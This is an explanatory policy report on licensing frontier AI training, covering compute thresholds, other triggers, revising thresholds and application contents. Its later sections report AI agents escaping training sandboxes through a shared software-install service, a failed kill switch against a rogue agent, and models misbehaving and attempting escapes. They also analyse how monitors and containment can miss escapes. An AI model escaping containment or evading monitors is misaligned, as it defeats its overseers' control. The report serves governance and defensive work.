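*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three advantages of compute. A large training run is detectable because it needs buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can restrict who gets the chips. Compute can also be quantified, so a law can set a threshold.

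The number is also available early. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate it before pre-training starts, since they have to reserve the chips by then anyway. The guidelines also give a formula based on the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. If 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s run at 40% of it for 4.8 million seconds, the total is 9.6×10^25 FLOP. The first section uses this same 56-day run as an example, but starts from the model's parameters and tokens. An inspector could calculate the total both ways and ask about any large difference.

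In practice, regulators rely on the figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify them.

Basing the duty on compute also keeps the number of applicants small. Belfield noted that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so smaller developers would not have to apply.

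### Compute thresholds in current law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission, report its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

The provider can use actual or forecast test scores to argue that its model is an exception, but it must meet its obligations while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot cite safeguards as grounds for an exception, because the Commission believes the underlying risk remains despite them. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute is therefore a first estimate of capability that either the provider or the Commission can challenge. Since 2 August 2026,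 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The EU threshold may now catch too many models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A regulator can handle notifications for tens of models fairly easily, but licensing each of them, with several hold points, would take far more staff.

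New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The Act covers anyone who starts training intending to use that much compute, so the duties can begin before the run reaches the threshold. It exempts some academic research.

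The 9.6×10^25 FLOP model in the example is well above the EU threshold but just below New York's. Another 5×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would push it above New York's threshold. If the developer had planned this from the start, New York's law would cover the project from the first day of training.

A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

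### GPT-5 and other models that compute understates

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that its final training run probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 nevertheless did better on many useful tasks, such as programming and searching for information. A compute threshold set between the two would have required a licence for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5, the more capable model.

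Post-training explains this. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New techniques then taught models to reason through a problem before answering, which made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that with these techniques, developers could get the same performance from a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

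Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had little time and too little suitable data to apply the new techniques to a larger model, and post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. Outsiders would find this forecast hard to check because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, companies do not necessarily disclose or even track exactly how much compute they use. Even if compute did rise again, a better training method could cause another fall.

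Most treaty proposals do not yet account for this change. Only one of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared gives a figure for post-training compute.

Training thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 5% of its attempts, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Whoever pays for the extra attempts has a far more capable tool without any further training. Connecting a model to software tools, or running many copies together, can have a similar effect. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and a training threshold would not have accounted for that number.

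Ansari (*Beyond Training*, 2026) examined the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer queries. He concluded that training compute is useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but cannot support a system of regulation by itself.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining the two kinds of compute in one measure:

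S = a × log(T) + b × log(I)

T is training compute, I is the compute used when the model runs, and a and b are weights. The paper calls the measure imperfect. It would be especially awkward for a licence issued before training, because the developer does not yet know how much compute its customers will use. The developer could declare a maximum and accept it as a condition of the licence. That would work for a model run on the developer's own servers, but nobody could enforce the maximum on people who had downloaded an open-weight model.

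### Rules for adding up related runs

A frontier model is often the product of several runs and may build on other models. A law that counts compute therefore needs rules about what belongs in the total. The European Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, are unusually specific:

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
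| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| Any other compute that directly changes the model's parameters | Failed experiments that teach only the staff something |

Synthetic data is training material that another model has generated. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 5×10^10 active parameters on 10^13 tokens, which takes 3×10^24 FLOP. A fifth of the tokens, 2×10^12, come from the large model in the earlier example, which has 4×10^11 active parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating the synthetic data adds 1.6×10^24 FLOP. The total is 4.6×10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

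If the developer generated five times as much text and kept only the best fifth, the synthetic data would add 8×10^24 FLOP. The total would then be 1.1×10^25, above the threshold, although the small model had trained on the same number of tokens. The 9.6×10^25 FLOP used to train the large model doesn't count in either case, though the small model may owe much of its ability to that training. If it did count, a modest model that learned from a few of a frontier model's answers would also be classed as a frontier model. A developer that learns from a rival's model also may not know how large that model is.

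Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 9.6×10^25 FLOP model, that is 3.2×10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore use 2×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, twice the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model, without taking on those duties. At the old ratio of 100 to one between pre-training and post-training, a third of the total is more than 30 times the compute the original developer used for all its post-training. The rule protects small companies that adapt models, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's abilities have changed.

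If a company adapting a systemic-risk model cannot know or estimate the compute used to train the original, its limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. In this example, the company would face a limit almost ten times stricter only because the original developer kept its compute secret.

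The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in the estimate. A developer could honestly report 8×10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.04×10^25. A licensing system could therefore require developers to notify the regulator of runs somewhat below the threshold.

Some questions remain difficult even with detailed rules. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a run that fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint should count twice, and how to count a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a developer using a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design. If the next model uses that design and stays below the threshold, it is unclear whether the law should still cover it.

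They worried that US states would answer such questions differently, so that a model might be regulated in one state but not in another. The same could happen between countries. An international system would need one set of counting rules as well as one threshold. Otherwise, a developer could choose the country whose rules gave the lowest total.

### Tests of capability

A capability trigger depends on what the model can do. For example, evaluators might ask the model to find and exploit flaws in test software, and the developer would need a licence if it scored above an agreed level. The US executive order of June 2026 uses a version of this trigger to choose models for its voluntary reviews.

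A capability trigger tracks danger more directly than a compute trigger does. If the tests are reliable, it could cover a small model trained using a larger one, or a model like GPT-5 that gained a lot from post-training.

A capability test, however, cannot determine whether a developer needs permission before training, because the model does not exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are most likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer could forecast the model's score, but it would benefit from forecasting a low one if the forecast decided whether it had to apply.

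A capability trigger could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under stricter rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public learns most of what it knows about these risks from developers. The law could instead require outside testing regardless of what the developer expects it to show, but it would then need another trigger to decide who has to be tested.

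A licensing body could avoid the timing problem by looking at the developer's previous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously suggest that regulation could apply to any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. The licensing body could require such a developer to apply before its next large training run. The evidence would be available before the run, but the rule would miss new companies and any developer whose next model was much more dangerous than its last.

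Lawmakers must also choose between a fixed capability threshold and one that moves with the frontier. The EU compares a model with the most advanced models of the time, and the Commission expects the threshold to change. A moving threshold keeps attention on the newest systems. But a fixed threshold makes more sense for specific dangers, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital is still dangerous after a better one appears.

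### Regulating the developer

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company as the trigger. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They do not say what duties should follow, but they mention possibilities ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences of nuclear power plants. Their trigger could therefore be used with or without a licence requirement.

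They mainly argue that a model is a poor unit for regulation. Developers constantly adjust, combine and connect models, and it is often unclear when the result is a new model. Some dangers do not come from a particular model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models that are each fairly safe could also be dangerous together, if one can act independently and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon.

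Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. Regulators approve medicines one by one, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise a bank as a whole, because a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. The Hugging Face attack fits this comparison well, since it resulted largely from failures in OpenAI's internal processes.

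GPT-5 also supports using company spending as the trigger. OpenAI's final training run shrank, but Epoch AI estimates that its total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A $1 billion spending test would have covered the company in both years. It would also exempt small companies, and legislators would not need to revise it every time training methods changed.

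A developer might try to avoid the duty to apply by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few businesses work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. This argument is persuasive within one country with strong courts, but it is weaker internationally, because a state laboratory may publish no accounts and $1 billion pays for different amounts of research in different countries.

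New York uses revenue instead of spending. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Among developers that already meet the compute test, only the large ones face the heavier duties, such as registering and publishing a safety framework. California and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

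Revenue is easy to audit, and including affiliates discourages companies from splitting up to avoid the threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with rich investors and no customers could train the world's most powerful model and still not count as a large developer under New York's law. Research spending is the better measure for licensing, particularly if the law includes planned spending.

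Company size also does not identify which activities need permission. A large developer trains many experimental models, and licensing them all would be impractical. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies disclose major decisions likely to increase capabilities substantially. That standard may be precise enough for disclosure, but a company that needs permission has to know in advance exactly which decisions require it, so the rule would still have to refer to compute or capability.

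### Combining the triggers

A law can apply when all of its triggers are met or when any one of them is. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied only to models that needed more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute, so that it would not spread to ordinary models as computing became cheaper. Requiring only one trigger covers more developers and makes the law harder to escape by staying below a single threshold.

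Three hypothetical developers show the difference:

| Developer | Compute above 10^26 FLOP? | Research spending above $1 billion? | Dangerous capability found after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company makes a very capable model with 6×10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new laboratory with a budget of $700 million trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| A small team uses a larger model's outputs to train one with 3×10^24 FLOP | No | No | Yes |

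A rule that applied only when both compute and spending were high would miss all three before training. A rule that applied when either was high would catch the leading company and the new laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another combination, which would regulate all the risky activities of any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. That would cover the new laboratory permanently, and the leading company if it had ever crossed that threshold.

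Once a developer is covered, the licensing body still has to choose which runs to examine. It could ask for a list of planned runs and require permission for those above a lower compute threshold. It could also require permission for any further training of a model that has already shown a dangerous ability, however little compute the training needs. Compute would then be used to sort the projects of companies already under supervision, and an error would matter less because the licensing body would still see the rest of the list. The drawback is that the largest companies would have to reveal much more about their research plans.

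No combination of these triggers would reliably catch the small team before training, because nothing about its size or compute distinguishes it from thousands of harmless projects. A capability test could still lead to a restriction on release if somebody tested the model in time. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict rules on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt such rules would work without close cooperation between countries. They would instead invest heavily in making power grids, hospitals and other essential systems harder to attack.

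## Setting the threshold and changing it later

A treaty that counts compute, because developers can calculate it before a run starts, still needs a number. Proposals differ on that number by a factor of a thousand. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only four give figures for training compute. One of the four comes from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten give these thresholds, in FLOP:

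| Proposal | Approval, licensing or reporting above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of older models |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The figures for Scher and colleagues match their draft. Koopmanschap and Barten class the range between 10^22 and 10^24 as monitoring, but the draft requires approval before such runs, so this is a licensing requirement. The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is doubtful. They mention 10^25 as a ceiling that other proposals often use, and write that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny", which is much weaker than a ban.

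Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets 10^25 FLOP as a level for reporting, and its 10^27 FLOP limit covers running a model as well as training it. The definitions on its website count every computation that could have affected an output, including data preparation. A model trained with 9×10^26 FLOP could therefore use at most another 10^26 FLOP to produce an answer.

Koopmanschap and Barten also list a maximum hardware speed of 10^19 FLOP/s for *A Narrow Path*. At that speed, a run would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If the limit applies to all the hardware in a run combined, developers would hit the speed limit long before they reached the ceiling on total compute.

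### Why the numbers differ

Even the same author has supported very different caps. In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Koopmanschap and Barten list a cap a thousand times higher for *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote. By the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, many companies had trained models above 10^24 FLOP.

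Setting a threshold is difficult mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that scaling laws do not settle the question, because they reveal little about particular abilities and assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

MIRI concludes that governments should set the compute threshold low. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Even so, it calls a threshold of 10^24 FLOP a gamble. It also expects that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that algorithms would improve in the meantime.

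Aguirre can accept a higher threshold because his cap is meant only to prevent runaway superintelligence. He relies on liability and safety standards to deal with weaker systems. He describes a compute limit as a somewhat blunt tool that probably would not stop AI capable of serious social disruption unless the limit were quite low.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross even the lower level by accident. Larger runs are easier to notice, which favours a higher threshold, but MIRI gave this consideration little weight.

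### Who each number would affect

MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much. This gives a rough idea of who would have to apply for a licence at each level:

| Threshold | Approximate cost of a run | Known models | Likely applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $10,000 | GPT-3, at about 3×10^23, is well above | University groups and small companies in many countries |
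| 10^24 | $1 million | DeepSeek-V3 (3×10^24), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24) are above | Perhaps dozens of developers |
| 10^25 | $10 million | GPT-4, at an estimated 2×10^25, is above | The main US and Chinese companies and a few others, such as Mistral in France |
| 10^26 | $100 million | The 9.6×10^25 example from the first section is just below | A small group of very well-funded companies |
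| 10^27 | $1 billion | | The richest companies, if any |

Suppose governments are choosing between licensing thresholds of 3×10^24 and 10^25 operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could train another model the size of R1 without permission only under the higher threshold, so China would have a reason to prefer it. An American company planning a run of 10^26 operations would need a licence in either case, so it might prefer the lower threshold, which would put its competitor under the same rules.

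A developer just above the proposed threshold wants to raise it, or to exempt models it has already trained. One just below wants the threshold to stay where it is, and above all a promise that it will not be lowered. That developer also has an interest in the counting rules, which could push it over the threshold.

A ban creates different incentives from a licence, because developers behind the frontier can keep training larger models until they reach the ceiling, while the leaders have to stop. A trailing country might welcome a ceiling somewhat above its own best model. The leading country would rather have one above its next model, or one so low that nobody could catch up. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models that predate the agreement, which would make it easier for the leaders to sign. But it would also give every developer a reason to finish its largest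 possible run before the agreement took effect.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large ones. American negotiators wanted Japan to scrap the battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was complete and kept it. In return, the treaty let the United States complete two battleships it had offered to scrap and let Britain build two new ones. The treaty also limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and navies then built many of almost exactly that size. AI developers would probably also plan training runs just below the threshold.

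Governments can disagree as much about how to measure compliance with a threshold as about where to set it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI treaty would need a similar allowance, since honest estimates of compute can be wrong by 30%.

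Negotiators can trade several terms. For example, a country might accept a lower licensing threshold in return for a higher ceiling or an exemption for its medical or self-driving systems.

### How a fixed number loses its meaning

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same result with less compute. If the improvement is steady, the amount needed after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

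C(0) is the compute needed today, and r is how many times more efficient training becomes each year. For a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Improvement per year (r) | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7×10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 4.6×10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 4.6×10^20 | 1.1 years |

At three times a year, a model that exceeds every threshold but 10^27 today would escape a 10^25 threshold in just over two years.

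These rates are very uncertain. The lowest comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, and MIRI wrote that more recent data seemed to show a much faster trend. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from three to 60 times a year. The highest rate probably could not last for three years, since that would mean a 216,000-fold improvement. Progress is also uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of average progress.

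A limit on compute might slow this progress by making it harder to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated how many past innovations researchers could still have discovered under various limits, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But the experiments are getting larger. If past trends continue, the median innovation that needs a significant amount of compute will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, so a ban at that level might then have more effect.

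But as computing becomes cheaper and companies spend more, ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

How a compute threshold should change depends on its purpose. Suppose a treaty starts at 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of capability, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it should fall to 3.7×10^23 FLOP after three years. If it is meant to cover only the largest runs, it should rise as those runs grow. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At a factor of four, the threshold should reach 6.4×10^26 FLOP after three years. Governments that want to do both will need two thresholds, or another trigger alongside compute.

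### Four ways to revise the number

The slowest method is an amendment that each country has to ratify. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses this method to add new chemicals. Its members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers refrigerants called HFCs, in October 2016, and the United States ratified it six years later. If the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 729 in six years. Ratification would be better suited to a change of principle, such as limiting the compute that models use when they run.

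For chemicals that the Montreal Protocol already covers, governments can tighten the limits by a vote. They must seek consensus first, and if that fails, they need two-thirds of the votes cast, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change normally binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. An adjustment in 1990 replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline up to 1996.

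An AI treaty could put its threshold in a technical annex and require any change to win majorities both of the countries that have frontier developers and of those that do not. Stricter limits may be harder to accept for AI than they were for CFCs, because CFC manufacturers were developing substitutes they could sell. A company whose next model becomes illegal may have nothing comparable to sell.

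The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses tacit acceptance. Under its main safety convention, governments adopt a technical change by a two-thirds vote. The change then takes effect unless more than a third of the member countries, or countries with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object by a deadline. A country that objects is not bound. Under the previous convention, two-thirds of the members had to actively accept each change, and the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never took effect because too few members accepted them.

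Under tacit acceptance, a government that does not object to a change is counted as consenting, but the process still takes at least 18 months under the safety convention. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of five in that time. Tacit acceptance also does not help if governments cannot agree to adopt the change. In October 2025, after strong American opposition, IMO members voted to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for their greenhouse gas emissions.

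The IMO's weighted objection would be hard to transfer to AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. If objections were weighted by chips instead of tonnage, China would have less than 6% of the total, or somewhat more if it owns some of the chips whose owners are unclear. China could not block a change by itself, but the United States probably could, because American companies own so many chips. China would be unlikely to accept this. If instead any country could exempt itself from a new limit by objecting, the countries with the largest developers could do so.

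The treaty could lower the threshold by an automatic formula, such as dividing it by three each year, which would need no new vote. But if the true rate of improvement were sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If the formula divided by six and the true rate were threefold, the threshold would be eight times too low.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. If a score that used to take 10^25 FLOP now takes 2×10^24, the threshold would fall by a factor of five. They add that the tests are imprecise and would need a substantial safety margin. A test-based formula would also give developers a reason to hide efficient methods, because revealing one would tighten the rules for every developer. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues,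 the body would run its own tests, which would not depend on what developers publish.

### The risk of a body that enlarges its own power

Lowering the threshold brings more developers under the body's control. If its staff can lower it themselves, they can expand their powers without asking any legislature, and they may want the larger budget that comes with more applicants. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General's emergency powers cover the training thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research, and the size of chip clusters that need monitoring. The commentary suggests that the cluster limit might have to fall from 16 H100s to eight. Owners of about $250,000 worth of chips would then come under international inspection.

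National courts may not accept such changes either. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that it could not enforce a later decision by Montreal Protocol members about the pesticide methyl bromide, because the decision was not US law. Congress could avoid this problem by authorising certain changes in advance, but it would probably want limits on them.

Withholding the power is also risky, because if nobody can lower the threshold quickly, the body loses control over more dangerous models each year. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a late reduction might not undo the damage. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can update the compute threshold, but the European Parliament or the governments of the member states can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the period. They can also revoke the power. The draft by Scher and colleagues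 has a similar check, a 30-day limit on emergency changes.

A treaty could also set a range within which the body could lower the threshold itself. The body might be free to lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to as little as 2×10^24 after publishing its evidence, while any further reduction would need a new vote by governments. Independent evaluators could supply the evidence, so that the staff who would gain power from a lower threshold did not also decide whether the facts justified it. If the threshold had to fall by a factor of three each year, this range would last about 18 months before the body needed governments' permission, or less than 11 months if it had to fall by a factor of six. A wider range would mean fewer negotiations, but governments would have to trust the body with more power.

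## The evidence an applicant would have to supply

A threshold determines which developers must apply, but not what their applications must contain. No official form exists, and the closest templates are *Certified Safe*, the scheme based on aircraft approval, and guidelines that OpenAI wrote for its own work after the July attack. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a licensing authority would have to extend them to pre-training and release.

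### An application before training

Besides the capability forecasts and the safety and security plans described earlier, *Certified Safe* requires details of the model and a training timetable. OpenAI's guidelines go into more detail about containment and monitoring. An application that drew on both could have seven parts:

| Part | What the developer supplies | How the authority could check it |
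|---|---|---|
| Purpose and size | The intended use, parameters, training tokens, total FLOP, data centre and dates | Compare the total with the chips and their running time |
| Predicted abilities | A range of scores for each checkpoint, with the results of smaller runs | Test the checkpoints |
| Security of the weights | Who has access, and what kind of attacker the data centre can resist | Have specialists try to steal a dummy file |
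| Containment | Plans of the sandboxes, the networks and every shared service | Have existing models try to escape |
| Monitoring | What the monitors read, what they miss and who answers alarms | Stage violations without warning the staff |
| Test plan | Which dangers the developer will test for, when, and with which safeguards off | Add tests of its own |
| Stopping conditions | The results and events that pause the run, and who gives the order | Order a practice stop |

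The containment plan has to cover more than the sandboxes. In July the agents got out through a shared service for installing software, which a description of the sandboxes alone would have left out. OpenAI now recommends using partly trained versions of its own frontier models to attack every service that a model could reach during training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. OpenAI cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. The authority would want new attempts as training proceeds, because a stronger model might escape where a weaker one failed.

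Monitoring costs money, which gives developers a reason to do less of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running a model. An application should therefore state what share of a model's activity the monitors cover.

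According to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines also require a run to pause automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. This rule would not have prevented the July attack, because staff answered the alert in June and judged it harmless. A stronger condition would keep the run paused until someone outside the training team agreed that the alert was harmless.

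The means of stopping a run also needs testing. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until the autumn of 2026, pointed to a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

A developer that writes its own test plan may leave out an essential test. *Certified Safe* recalls that in 1937 an American company's laboratory cleared a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. Under the scheme, the regulator therefore lists what the developer must show about the finished model, and the developer proposes an experiment for each item.

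The authority should also see the arguments against the run. OpenAI's guidelines call for a dissent report, in which an employee from outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety documents. The training team must reply. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the documents, and each can veto the run.

A mandatory dissent report to the authority might have helped in 2026. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation, found that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

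### What the developer adds before release

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare AI licensing with US nuclear regulation, in which a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. The second application for a model would contain results instead of forecasts. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer carries out the agreed experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets the legal conditions of release, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

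Much of the evidence from the first application no longer helps when the developer applies to release the model. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model. Customers want a model that can use the internet, so a release application has to show that the model behaves well with that access and that the product's safeguards work. The application should also identify the exact version of the model, report failed tests as well as successful ones, describe who will get access, and explain how the developer would withdraw the model.

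The application should also include a record of how the model behaved when used inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When a few employees used it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed. In some cases, each action looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences, and then restored limited use.

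The record would be more informative if it included failed attempts at misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, criticised OpenAI's guidelines because he saw nothing in them that would count an attempt as an incident if the developer had prevented it. Without such a rule, a developer with a strong sandbox could report a clean record for a model that had repeatedly tried to escape.

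### A short safety case

A safety case explains why a model is safe by linking each piece of evidence to a claim, which a collection of documents alone does not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

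For a reinforcement learning run, the main claim might be that the agents will not damage any computer outside the data centre. A much simplified case would support it like this:

1. Agents cannot normally leave their sandboxes. In 10,000 attempts by the developer's strongest existing models, 100 succeeded, so the sandboxes held 99% of the time.
2. Monitors notice most escapes. Staff staged 500 escapes, and the monitors raised an alarm in 490 of them, or 98%.
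3. An alarm stops the run before an agent can do harm outside. In 20 unannounced drills, the run stopped within two minutes.

A reviewer can use this structure to see which assumptions to question. If the first two figures are right and the failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in 1% × 2% of attempts, or one in 5,000. The number of escapes to expect also depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If agents made 50,000 attempts, about ten would escape unnoticed. The failures may not be independent, since an agent clever enough to leave the sandbox may also know how to avoid the monitors.

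The developer could respond by adding a second barrier, running fewer agents or accepting a narrower claim. From a checklist, the reviewer would have learned that the run had sandboxes, monitors and drills, but might have learned nothing about the ten escapes.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but worried that, by listing risks one by one, they leave out any that nobody has thought of.

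### The burden of proof and the acceptable risk

In an approval system, the applicant has the burden of proof, so the authority refuses approval if the evidence is missing or unclear. Under liability law, the person who suffered harm normally has to prove the case.

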